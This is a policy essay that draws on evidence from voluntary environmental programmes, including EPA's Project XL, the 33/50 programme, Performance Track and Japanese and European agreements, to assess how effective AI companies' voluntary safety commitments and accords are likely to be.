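Intel did not leave, but EPA's *Final Project Agreement Renewal for the Intel Corporation Ocotillo Site Project XL* (2001) still raised the VOC limit to 49 tons, to allow for growth beyond the first two factories. The new limit was almost the same as the one EPA had estimated for an ordinary permit. The limit for fine particles doubled to 10 tons. The parties did tighten the caps on phosphine, a poisonous gas, and sulfuric acid to one ton each, but Intel gave up very little by agreeing to this, because the plant had been emitting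 less than a hundredth of a ton of either.

Emissions per unit of production are better evidence of improvement. By 1999 Intel's VOC emissions per unit had fallen to 26 per cent of their 1997 level. Total emissions had hardly changed, so output by Intel's measure must have more than tripled. However, Intel calculated output by dividing the area of silicon it processed by the width of its smallest transistor, so shrinking the transistor from 0.35 to 0.25 microns raised measured output by 40 per cent without any extra silicon. Starting from 1997 may also have exaggerated the improvement, because Fab 12 was still new that year. EPA had told NRDC that it expected comparisons with similar plants, but its 2001 report compared the site only with the caps, the estimated permit and the site's own past performance.

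Intel's voluntary promises went further beyond the law. In 1999 it recycled 67 per cent of its solid waste and sent water equal to 61 per cent of its fresh-water use for treatment and reuse, against a goal of 55 per cent for each. It also kept its buildings 1,000 feet from homes, although the city's building code required only about 56. No rule required any of this, but Intel might have done some of it anyway, since water is scarce in Arizona and recycling can save money.

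Nobody could enforce these promises. The 1996 agreement, as published by EPA, provided that if Intel fell too far behind on a goal, the parties would renegotiate the goal or its deadline. In January 1999 they lowered one goal, the share of water for Intel's cooling towers and landscaping that had to be treated water, from 100 to 95 per cent. Intel was already spending $300,000 a year on treatment and said that going further would need significant extra investment. It reached 98 per cent that year, so the change made little difference. But a company facing a more expensive promise could have used the same clause to escape it.

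### Why 3M failed and Weyerhaeuser succeeded

3M proposed a similar cap for its adhesives factory in Hutchinson, Minnesota. Under the draft permit, 3M would have reported its emissions online, kept toxic releases within the state's health values and accepted third-party audits, all of which environmental groups usually want. But the draft also contained worrying exemptions. Steinzor found that 3M would not have had to report an emergency release of hazardous pollutants, however large, if the factory stayed within its annual cap. A release could therefore expose neighbours to dangerous pollution in one afternoon without exceeding the cap.

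The talks ran into the baseline problem from the example. 3M normally emitted less than its permit allowed, partly because it had voluntarily installed controls, and it wanted credit for that. It also could not say what the factory would make in the future. Its actual emissions might therefore have risen under a deal presented as an environmental improvement, and national environmental groups objected.

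Lund reports that EPA and 3M worked out a formula called a "comparative actions test". It combined the production lines into one baseline, left some room for expansion and gave partial credit for the earlier controls. The formula was so complicated that they would have struggled to explain it to the public, and 3M did not want EPA to be able to enforce it. According to Wiessner, 3M feared that EPA might accuse it of breaking the agreement even while its emissions were below both the new caps and the old rules, which would have left it answering to two systems at once. 3M also wanted EPA to protect the deal with a site-specific rule. But the company needed a permit to get its products to market, and it withdrew as that deadline approached.

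Wiessner blames both sides and thinks EPA had advertised a bolder programme than it was ready to run. Participants had spent thousands of hours on the permit, and its failure discouraged other Minnesota companies. Some local environmentalists were pleased because they suspected 3M of gaming the system. The ordinary rules still applied at Hutchinson, so the public kept its existing protections but lost the audits and extra reporting.

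Weyerhaeuser's negotiations over a pulp mill in Oglethorpe, Georgia, began less promisingly. According to Steinzor, the company's draft included a ten-page list of exemptions. Weyerhaeuser wanted to escape future state and local fees on its waste and to drop its spill-control plan. In March 1996 EPA's regional staff questioned many of these requests because the staff could not explain how the environment would benefit overall.

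The deal that Lund describes was much more specific. Weyerhaeuser would cut the wastewater from its bleaching plant, the biggest concern at pulp mills, and in return could choose how to cut air pollution about as much as a federal standard would require. EPA was flexible about the baseline years, so Weyerhaeuser got credit for some of its earlier voluntary work. The company expected to avoid $10 million in capital spending and save $376,000 a year by reusing waste lime and combining its reports.

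Weyerhaeuser and 3M both wanted credit for past performance, but Weyerhaeuser could name the pollution it would cut and the standard it would match, while 3M wanted a cap for products it could not yet describe. Intel asked for much the same freedom as 3M and got it, partly, it seems, because its factory was new and had no past emissions that would have made the cap look like a step backwards. Intel also signed before EPA adopted the stricter test. A company's success in XL therefore depended on its plant's history and its timing, as well as on how much good its proposal would do.

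### What the negotiations cost

Other companies also found the process slow. Andersen, a window manufacturer in Minnesota, wanted relief from only two federal rules, yet Wiessner expected it to wait more than four years for its permit. U.S. Filter, which recycled hazardous waste, had to drop half of its proposal when its main customer gave up waiting and bought its own equipment.

*The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999) examines why 11 projects cost an average of about $460,000 each. Krupnick and colleagues attribute about half of the total to dealing with the regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Only about a fifth came from negotiating with stakeholders, although many people had expected the public meetings to be the main expense. Companies and officials mostly blamed the unclear definition of superior performance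 and poor coordination within EPA. Wiessner counted at least five EPA organisations with a say in each project.

Complicated proposals cost the most. Every project in the more expensive half of the sample either covered several sites or asked for an emissions cap in place of repeated air permits, and no project in the cheaper half asked for such a cap. This was a problem for a programme meant to test new ideas, because the most innovative proposals were also the most expensive.

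The survey has limits. The researchers compared 23 characteristics across only 11 projects, so some of the patterns could be due to chance, although the link with complexity is plausible and fits what happened to 3M. They did the interviews in autumn 1998, before EPA simplified its procedure. They also had little information on what EPA's headquarters spent, so the true cost to the public was probably higher.

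A large plant could still save more than it spent on negotiating. If Weyerhaeuser's negotiations cost $350,000, the average for a company, its savings would have covered them in less than a year. OSi, a chemical company that expected to save $800,000 over five years, would have needed a little over two years at the same cost. A small firm with smaller savings might never have recovered the money.

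### What the programme left behind

EPA hoped to have 50 projects running within two years of its May 1995 notice. It reached that number by January 2001, almost four years late. Not all were factories like Intel's, because EPA had also invited proposals from communities and federal facilities. One project covered the redevelopment of the Atlantic Steel site, and another let small businesses in Massachusetts certify their own compliance. At least some agreements were being reached faster than before. The first phase of Atlantic Steel took eight months from early discussions to a signed agreement.

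Seven projects had been running for more than a year, and Lund reports that all the companies in ongoing projects were meeting or exceeding their commitments. An assessment of three projects found that they had eliminated 20,853 tons of common air pollutants and 2,636 tons of VOCs. But these totals mean little without a baseline. If EPA had counted the gap between Intel's emissions and what an ordinary permit was estimated to allow as a reduction, Intel would have eliminated more than 30 tons of VOCs in 1997 without changing anything. A company whose cap is more than twice its emissions will also easily meet its commitment.

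Lund has a stronger case on what EPA learned. Two compliance methods tested at Weyerhaeuser's mill became options in the national rule for pulp and paper mills. Merck's project led EPA to approve some production changes in advance for other drug manufacturers, and EPA included one of 3M's ideas in its rules for makers of magnetic tape even though 3M's own deal had failed. Once EPA put an idea into a general rule, competitors could use it without negotiating their own deals.

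The critics were right about the early programme, but EPA responded to some of their complaints. Steinzor had called for a definition of superior performance and money for independent technical advice, and EPA later provided a version of each. Wiessner later made almost the opposite criticism to Steinzor's. After three projects in Minnesota, she concluded that XL's solutions were still tied to the existing system and sometimes "completely inside" it. The Intel permit supports this view, since it complied with the county's existing rules. EPA's caution limited both the damage a bad deal could do and what companies could try.

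When Lund wrote in 2000, EPA had no settled plan for XL after the fiftieth project. In July 2001, EPA's *Notice of Public Meetings; Extension of Intel Project XL* (2001) called the Intel pilot successful and proposed extending it for another five years, which led to its renewal that November. EPA stopped taking new XL proposals in the early 2000s. EPA could end the programme without a new law because Congress had never made it permanent.

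## Why would a company promise more than the law requires?

Unlike the companies in Project XL, the six that signed the White House accord had no federal rule to escape, so they needed other reasons to sign. Economists have paid most attention to the threat of a stricter law.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a bargain between a polluter and a regulator who both know that a law may follow if they fail to agree. The company accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by its probability. The regulator compares the net benefits to society in the same way. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write out both conditions. In a simplified form, *a* is the amount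 of pollution the company removes, *L* is the amount the law would require, and *p* is the law's probability:

- The company accepts if C(a) ≤ p × C(L), where C is its cost.
- The regulator accepts if U(a) ≥ p × U(L), where U is the public benefit minus that cost.

Suppose that removing *a* units of pollution costs the company a² and brings the public a benefit of 20a. The net benefit is greatest at 10 units, so the law would require 10, at a cost of 100. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, refusing a deal costs the company 25 on average, so it will agree to remove up to 5 units. The regulator expects a net benefit of 25 from waiting, and a deal for about 1.34 units would bring the same net benefit. Both would therefore accept any target between 1.34 and 5 units.

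Waiting would have a one-in-four chance of removing 10 units and would otherwise remove nothing, for an average of 2.5. A regulator with all the bargaining power would get 5 units, twice that average, while a company with all the power would remove only 1.34. The regulator might accept 1.34 because it counts the company's savings as a benefit to society. The plant's neighbours, who get cleaner air but none of the savings, would do better to wait than to accept anything below 2.5.

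Both limits rise with the probability of the law:

| Probability of the law | Least the regulator accepts | Average from waiting | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.34 | 2.5 | 5.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.93 | 5.0 | 7.07 |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | 7.5 | 8.66 |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 10.00 |

Segerson and Miceli found that a stronger threat of legislation generally produces a better deal. But unless the law is certain to pass, the average cleanup expected from waiting for it always falls between the least the regulator would accept in a deal and the most the company would accept. A deal near the regulator's minimum can therefore leave more pollution than waiting would on average.

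A deal can also cost less to carry out than a law. If flexibility cut the cost to a quarter, roughly as it did at the Yorktown refinery, the company would agree to remove all 10 units even at a probability of 0.25, because removing them would cost it only 25.

The model optimistically assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and that the company keeps its word. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, used similar models and could not rule out deals that leave society worse off. When several companies are involved, free-riding is also a problem, because each would like the others to make the cuts that prevent legislation. The regulator must also be able to keep its side of the deal. Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*, compared cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France and concluded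 that regulators find it harder to make credible commitments where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy.

Evidence from real programmes only modestly supports the theory. According to *Resources* (2007), energy programmes with stronger incentives did slightly better than those with weak ones, and all the effects were below 10 per cent.

### Other reasons to sign

Some promises are profitable. Customers may prefer a cleaner brand, and a good reputation can help a company attract staff and investors. Fleckinger and Glachant's model covers only pollution cuts beyond those that are profitable for such reasons, so it explains the part of a promise that costs the company money.

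Companies may also want relief from rules they already face. EPA's later Performance Track programme offered such relief to members in general, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008).

Early action can also give a company influence over a later rule. Arimura, Kaneko and colleagues describe in *Political Economy of Voluntary Approaches* how Japan's environment ministry tried to set up a register of factories' chemical releases in the 1990s. The business federation Keidanren objected because it wanted industry to choose the chemicals and worried that disclosure would hurt companies' reputations. The ministry let Keidanren run a voluntary inventory from 1997. Two years later a law made reporting compulsory, but it was gentler on industry because each plant's figures stayed unpublished unless somebody asked for them.

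Something similar may have happened with AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Anthropic had published a model framework explicitly to inform lawmakers. The companies' existing practices may have made these laws easier to pass but also less demanding.

### When a promise prevents the law

A voluntary promise may reduce the probability that a law is passed, which the basic model treats as fixed. This is the most serious objection to treating such promises as a gain for the public.

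Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that because citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, a company can deter them by voluntarily doing just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. In the example above, a law requiring the company to remove 10 units is worth 200 to the public and costs the company 100. If a campaign certain to win that law would cost 40, the company can voluntarily remove 8 units at a cost of 64. This gives the public 160, the same as it would gain from the law after paying for the campaign. If the campaign would cost 120, the company needs to remove only 4 units, at a cost of 16. Companies can therefore offer less when their opponents are poorly organised, because campaigning costs those opponents more.

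The public isn't necessarily worse off, since it saves the cost of campaigning for a law. But it has no law to rely on if the company later abandons its promise.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. This fits their theory, but places with many conservationists probably also have customers and employees who care about pollution, so reputation could explain some of the effect.

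Fleckinger and Glachant show that a promise can also weaken a regulator. In their model, the regulator can make the law more likely by working for it, for example by gathering evidence for the legislature. Suppose that raising the law's probability to p costs the regulator 200p². If the company has made no cuts, the law would bring a net benefit of 100, and the regulator would raise the probability to 0.25. If the company first cuts 2 units voluntarily, the law's net benefit falls to 64, and the regulator would raise the probability only to 0.16. The most the company would accept in a later deal then falls from 5 units to 4.4. Early cuts are therefore bad for society when a tough regulator would have negotiated a better deal anyway, but good when the regulator can only legislate.

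Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes when political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. If a company makes a weak promise and no law follows, the promise may not be the reason, because a law may never have been likely.

### Japan's agreements with individual factories

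Japan has the best-known example of firm-specific agreements that worked. In December 1964 the city of Yokohama, which had no legal authority over polluters, negotiated an agreement with a power plant on its reclaimed coast that set stricter limits than the law required. According to Yokohama City's *Environmental Conservation Agreement* (2024), officials first collected data on residents' health, studied the winds and forecast future air pollution.

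Other local governments copied the idea. *Environmental Protection Agreements in Japan and the United States* (Ridgley, 1996) reports that more than 40,000 companies had signed agreements by October 1992. Emission limits could be 50 per cent stricter than the legal standard. Some agreements specified fuels, working hours or how much a factory could produce, and some let citizens' groups inspect the site. Many had renegotiation clauses that required companies to keep up with the latest technology. A company that broke its agreement might have to publish the details in a newspaper, lose its municipal water supply or shut down. Even so, negotiations took between a month and a year, compared with almost 17 months for Intel's XL deal.

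In *Japanese voluntary environmental agreements* (2002), Welch and Hibiki say that bargaining power and reciprocity helped make the agreements effective. Their study of the industrial city of Kitakyushu, *An institutional framework for analysis of voluntary policy* (2003), attributes the agreements' effectiveness there to inadequate national and local laws, pressure from citizens, and the city's regulatory power and other resources.

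The evidence that bargaining power led companies to sign is strong. Ridgley describes cities that sold reclaimed land in return for concessions, and that controlled building permits, sewers and water. Sometimes an official only had to hint at a delay. Angry residents could also block construction, and companies often named public approval as their main reason for signing. It is harder to tell whether companies cooperated out of reciprocity or fear. A city might shield a factory from complaints if they had an agreement, which gave the company a reason to cooperate, but the company also knew that it would need the city's permission again.

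Schneider's (2012) *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements* goes further and denies that these agreements were voluntary. Schneider argues that companies signed because of an immediate threat from local officials rather than an abstract threat of future regulation. Schneider classifies the agreements as informal command and control, which was flexible and potentially very effective but lacked transparency and accountability. This explanation is more consistent with the cities' control over land and permits than one in which companies worry only about legislation.

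It is less certain how much the agreements reduced pollution. *Pollution control agreements in Japan* (Matsuno, 2007) reports that earlier case studies credited them with cutting sulphur oxides more than any other policy did. Matsuno's two surveys also confirmed that the agreements had largely controlled traditional industrial pollution. But Japan's air was improving for other reasons too. The World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005) attributes 42 per cent of Kitakyushu's reduction in sulphur dioxide to cleaner fuel, 33 per cent to energy savings and recycling, and 25 per cent to equipment that removed sulphur from exhaust gases. An agreement could have required the cleaner fuel or the equipment, but the oil shocks of the 1970s gave companies a reason to save energy anyway.

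Factories in Yokkaichi cut sulphur oxide emissions from over 100,000 tons in 1971 to 17,000 in 1975, after asthma patients won damages in court and the prefecture imposed a binding limit on total emissions. Japanese governments could therefore also get very large cuts through ordinary regulation. The agreements were probably most useful where a city had no power to set binding limits, as in Yokohama in 1964.

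### The threat facing AI developers

It helps that there are few frontier developers. Arimura and colleagues argue that Japan's voluntary approach works best with a small number of companies, because each has less chance to free-ride. It is harder to tell how much binding regulation the developers have reason to expect.

State laws have made modest rules more likely. CSIS reports that California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Where these laws apply, a company gives up nothing by promising what they already require. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires third-party evaluation, which lawmakers had removed from both earlier laws, so mandatory outside checks have also become more likely. Much stricter rules look less likely than they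 did in 2024, when California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

The strictness of a possible law matters as much as its probability. In the earlier example, the company would agree to remove at most about 3.5 units if it faced a 75 per cent chance of a law requiring 4, but it would agree to remove 5 if it faced a 25 per cent chance of a law requiring 10.

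Federal attempts to override state AI laws reduce the threat of strict rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it, which left the states free to act. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. Under such a law, companies would be certain to face some federal duties but would no longer risk tougher state ones. The law would also solve the credibility problem that Delmas and Terlaak identified, because the White House cannot by itself promise a company that states won't impose their own rules.

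The United States still had no federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026. Stalled bills in Congress make a national mandate less likely in the short term. But states can keep legislating as long as Congress doesn't pass a bill to pre-empt them.

The threat can also rise suddenly. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing during the same period, as the bargaining model predicts, although the timing doesn't prove that the threat persuaded them. The June executive order kept vetting voluntary, which lowered the threat again. That month the government also used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a second model, Fable.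 These controls were closer to the immediate leverage of a Japanese city than to the distant prospect of a law.

The accord probably reduced the chance of legislation. According to Basu, it made self-regulation Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Those failures might otherwise have strengthened the case for a law, although Trump's opposition to regulation had already made one unlikely.

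The Congress that sits from January 2027 makes legislation more likely again. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Companies have a reason to negotiate before Congress acts if they doubt he would use the veto, but otherwise they have little reason to offer more than they did in the accord.

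## Did companies in voluntary programmes do better than they would have anyway?

Pollution usually fell at companies that joined voluntary programmes, but it was often falling at other companies too. After allowing for that, researchers found that most of the programmes they studied had little or no effect. Energy programmes typically cut emissions by about 5 per cent. EPA's 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals may have done considerably better, although economists disagree. In Britain, factories that accepted targets in return for a tax discount saved less energy than factories that paid the full tax.

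### Why a fall in emissions proves little

Suppose a voluntary programme starts in 1990, and researchers have figures for an average member and an average non-member for the five years before and after.

| Emissions in tons | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 130 | 100 | 70 |
| Non-member | 120 | 100 | 80 |

The agency could truthfully announce that members had cut their emissions by 30 per cent. But non-members cut theirs by 20 per cent, perhaps because new machinery is cleaner or because a new law applied to everyone. The programme therefore seems to have prevented only 10 tons of emissions. Even that estimate is too high, because members had also cut 10 tons more than non-members in the five years before the programme began, and may just have continued that trend.

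Selection effects make it harder to compare members with non-members. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, give the example of a plant with an environmentally minded manager, which is more likely to join a programme but would also have polluted less outside it. Comparing such plants with non-members would overstate the programme's effect. But if the dirtiest plants are keenest to join, a simple comparison will make members look worse than non-members.

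Economists often correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't in two steps. They estimate how likely each company was to join from facts such as its size, past emissions and number of inspections, then account for that estimate when measuring the programme's effect. The result can still be biased if the first step misses something important, and no dataset records how much a manager cares about pollution. Following each plant over several years helps, because the comparison then removes the effect of anything about the plant that stays the same. An official rule that decides which companies can join for reasons unrelated to their plans is better still, as happened with the British energy tax.

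Even a good comparison of members and non-members can miss part of a programme's effect. If the programme makes the whole industry expect a law, non-members may clean up too, and the gap between the two groups will be smaller than the programme's full effect.

### EPA's 33/50 programme

EPA launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. EPA wrote to the heads of about 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 agreed to take part, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Companies did not have to promise a particular cut and faced no penalty for dropping out. Members got certificates, publicity and a chance to learn from one another.

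By 1995 releases were 55 per cent below their 1988 level, and EPA had announced that it met its goal a year early. But Bi and Khanna report that only 72 per cent of this fall came after 1991. EPA sent its first invitations in 1991, so the programme can't have caused most of the other 28 per cent. The 1988 baseline also let companies take credit for cuts they had made before joining.

Other rules also pushed companies to make these cuts. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was forcing them to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Those two chemicals made up about 14 per cent of the 1988 total and fell by 86 per cent during the programme, while the other 15 fell by 40 per cent. The two therefore account for roughly a quarter of the total fall. Congress had also put the 33/50 chemicals on a list of hazardous air pollutants in 1990, which gave companies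 reason to expect strict limits later.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, made the best-known case that the programme worked. They studied chemical companies, corrected for selection, and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered members' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. The lower return suggests that members were doing something that cost money rather than joining in name only.

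Later studies questioned this result. Vidovic and Khanna's *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007) covered more industries and used data up to 1995. The effect disappeared once they accounted for cuts companies had made before the programme and for changes that affected every company in a given year. (Two different economists called Khanna have worked on 33/50.) Gamper-Rabindran's *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006) left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals. According to Bi and Khanna, it found significant reductions in some industries but not others, and raised the possibility that some companies had reduced their releases simply by sending more waste for recycling.

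The definition of a member also varies between studies. EPA and most researchers counted a company as taking part even if only one of its plants did. Bi and Khanna found that the member companies they could trace owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. Counting all of these plants as members includes more than four that had not joined for every one that had, which probably makes the programme look weaker than it was.

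Studies that used records of which plants had joined still disagreed. Vidovic and Khanna compared participating and non-participating plants among 2,034 owned by 197 member companies. They found that more polluting plants were more likely to join, but that joining had no effect on emissions. Bi and Khanna studied 12,463 plants, including many whose owners had not joined, and found that emissions fell 35 per cent faster each year at participating plants. If other plants cut emissions by 10 per cent a year, for example, participating plants would cut theirs by 13.5 per cent. The effect held for the 15 chemicals that did not damage the ozone layer. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found significantly faster cuts at participating plants, but a weaker effect when it counted whole companies as members.

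The two studies most likely conflict because they used different comparison groups. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants with the same kind of owner, which removes the effect of a company's wish for good publicity. But a company that had promised cuts might have made them at any of its plants, including those that never signed up, and their test would then miss part of the programme's effect. Bi and Khanna's wider comparison avoids that problem, but it may count cuts that companies were already planning when they joined as effects of the programme.

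The 33/50 programme probably had some effect, mostly on the plants that joined at the start. In Bi and Khanna's draft, plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did no better than plants that never joined. The later joiners may have joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. Innes and Sam found lower releases among members both during the programme and in the three years after it ended, which counts against the idea that members only made sooner the cuts they would have made anyway.

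### Performance Track

EPA ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 to reward plants with the best environmental performance. To get in, a plant needed a good compliance record, a formal system for managing its environmental impact, and contact with its local community. It also had to commit to as many as four goals that went beyond the law, and had three years to meet them. EPA gave members public recognition, lighter rules, and low priority for routine inspections.

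*Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007) examined a random sample of 40 Performance Track members. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their goals. EPA replied that these were "stretch" goals, which it had never expected every plant to reach, and that the 30 plants had together met half of their 118 goals. Stretch goals are reasonable as a company's internal targets, but they are less useful to the public, who can't tell from them how much cleaner a plant will be.

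The 40 plants in the sample improved by 16 per cent on average on the measures they had chosen, although five got worse. But members reported only on those measures, so a plant could save water while using more energy and still look like a success. Totals for the whole programme were erratic. In 2005 EPA missed five of its six targets for members, and their use of materials rose by 150,000 tons when it was supposed to fall by 15,000. EPA met three of the six the following year.

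The Office of Inspector General also compared the sample with other plants in the same industries:

| Measure | Better than the industry | Worse than the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (35 plants that had been inspected) | 22 had no problems and did better on every measure | 13 did worse than average on at least one measure |
| Toxic releases in 2003 (27 plants that reported them) | 22 released less than average | 5 released more than average |

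EPA took these results as proof that its members led their peers. Most of them probably were cleaner than average, but EPA had chosen them for their good records, so this doesn't show that the programme made them cleaner. The figures on toxic releases are also less impressive than they look, because a few very large polluters can raise an industry's average so far that most of its plants fall below it. Members did tend to be large plants themselves, however, which makes a below-average figure more impressive. Releases had fallen at 14 of the 27 plants since they joined and risen at four, but the report did not compare those changes with changes at similar plants outside the programme.

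In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash looked more directly at what set members apart. They studied membership records and EPA's screening of applicants, compared five pairs of similar plants, one a member and the other not, and surveyed many members and non-members. They found no sign that members were bad environmental actors, and little evidence that they outperformed similar plants. Members differed in their liking for recognition and for dealing with government and community groups, and Coglianese and Nash call them "organizational extroverts" in The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*. Managers at similar non-member plants also cared about the environment, but they saw a voluntary programme as a costly distraction from running the plant.

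Judging companies by what they publish creates a selection effect. A company that seeks publicity produces more reports, wins more awards and gives better interviews than a quiet one, so it will look like a leader.

EPA admitted about 75 per cent of applicants to Performance Track. The plants it admitted had better records than those it rejected, but EPA collected no data for comparing them with plants that never applied. Coglianese and Nash showed that EPA therefore had no basis for its claims of success, but the missing data also kept them from showing that the programme had no effect. Lisa Jackson, who became head of EPA in January 2009, had already called Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs", and she closed it within months. It had 547 members at the time, a tiny fraction of the plants EPA regulated.

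### Energy and climate programmes

The broadest comparison is *Reality Check* (2007), in which Morgenstern and Pizer collected studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Five asked businesses to use less energy or emit less carbon dioxide. The other two were 33/50 and a programme that encouraged Californian households to save energy. The results below come from Morgenstern and Pizer's summary of the book in the magazine *Resources*.

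| Programme | What companies agreed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise, United States | Steps that each company chose for itself | Little or no effect on fuel use and slightly more electricity use than at similar non-members; no difference after two years |
| Industry declaration, Germany | Cuts in fuel use of up to 20% by 2005 | Cement makers' efficiency improved about as fast as it had over the previous two decades |
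| Keidanren plan, Japan | Emissions no higher in 2010 than in 1990 | On track, but a weak economy had also held emissions down |
| Climate change agreements, Britain | Targets for each industry, with a discount on an energy tax | Emissions well below the targets, but only modest gains over business as usual |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Energy audits and the improvements they identified, with a tax rebate | Savings of 2% to 8% |

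In Germany and Britain, as at Intel, meeting a target was little evidence that companies had done better than they would have anyway. German industry had fulfilled most of its promises by 2000, five years early, which suggests that it had promised too little. In Britain, a company that missed its target could buy emission rights from one that had beaten its own. If the targets had been hard to meet, many companies would have wanted to buy and the price would have risen, but there were few trades and the price stayed low.

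The energy programmes typically had an effect of around 5 per cent. The estimate for 33/50 was much higher, at up to 28 per cent, but all the doubts about that programme apply to this figure. Morgenstern and Pizer suggest that toxic chemicals were easier to address through voluntary action. They harm people who live near the plant, who are likely to complain, and in 1991 few companies had looked for ways to reduce them. Companies already had a reason to save energy because they paid for it.

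A five per cent improvement is still worth having when it costs the government little, but it may not last. The economists Morgenstern and Pizer warn in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that companies tend to make the most profitable improvements first and that the most cooperative companies join first, so a programme's progress can slow. Members may also be doing only what other companies will do a few years later, which would explain why the difference between members and non-members disappeared so quickly in Climate Wise.

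### British factories that took targets instead of a tax

Britain's climate change agreements allow a more demanding test, because factories outside them paid the full Climate Change Levy, a tax introduced in 2001. Factories covered by an agreement paid only 20 per cent of the levy. The agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all of those eligible.

*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) used official production data to compare factories that paid the full tax with factories that got the discount. To deal with selection, it relied on differences in eligibility that did not depend on a factory's own plans for using energy. The full tax strongly reduced electricity use and energy intensity (energy used per unit of output). The discounted factories had all joined an agreement (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2011, *The Impacts of the Climate Change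 Levy on Manufacturing*), so the targets were a poor substitute for the tax that the government gave up.

Martin and colleagues found that the full tax had no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or closures. The study could have missed a small effect, but its findings make the discount hard to defend, because the usual argument for such a discount is that the full tax would drive factories out of business or abroad.

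The factories that received the discount may well have used somewhat less energy than they would have with neither the tax nor the targets. A government that cannot pass a tax might reasonably settle for that, but one that already has a tax needs to compare the agreements with it, just as it would compare a waiver with the rule it sets aside.

### A better result in Denmark

Denmark also traded tax relief for agreements, on stricter terms. From 1996 it taxed businesses' carbon dioxide emissions and refunded almost all of the tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement with the national energy agency. According to Resources, the agreements contained no numerical targets. Each company underwent a verified energy audit and had three years to make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that failed to had to repay the entire rebate.

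This design avoids much of the trouble over baselines. The audit produced a list of specific tasks, such as installing new equipment, and an official could check whether the company had done them. Nobody had to forecast how much energy the company would have used in 2000 or negotiate a percentage cut from that figure.

Evaluators put the savings from the Danish agreements at between 2 and 8 per cent. The higher figure comes from a study of only a few companies, and most of the savings came in the early years, when there was more left to improve. It is also unclear whether the agreements did better than the full tax would have. The Danish case is therefore favourable only by the modest standards of voluntary programmes, though it had the advantage that the government could specify what it was getting for its money.

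### How AI companies scored on their 2023 promises

The closest AI equivalent to these evaluations is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that signed the eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

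The average score was just over half, or 52 per cent in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple bottom with 13 per cent. Of the other companies that later signed the 2026 accord, Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Meta 67 and Nvidia 50. (The sixth signatory, xAI, had not made the 2023 commitments.)

Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's controls. Companies also averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Every company published something about what its models could do, but each had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

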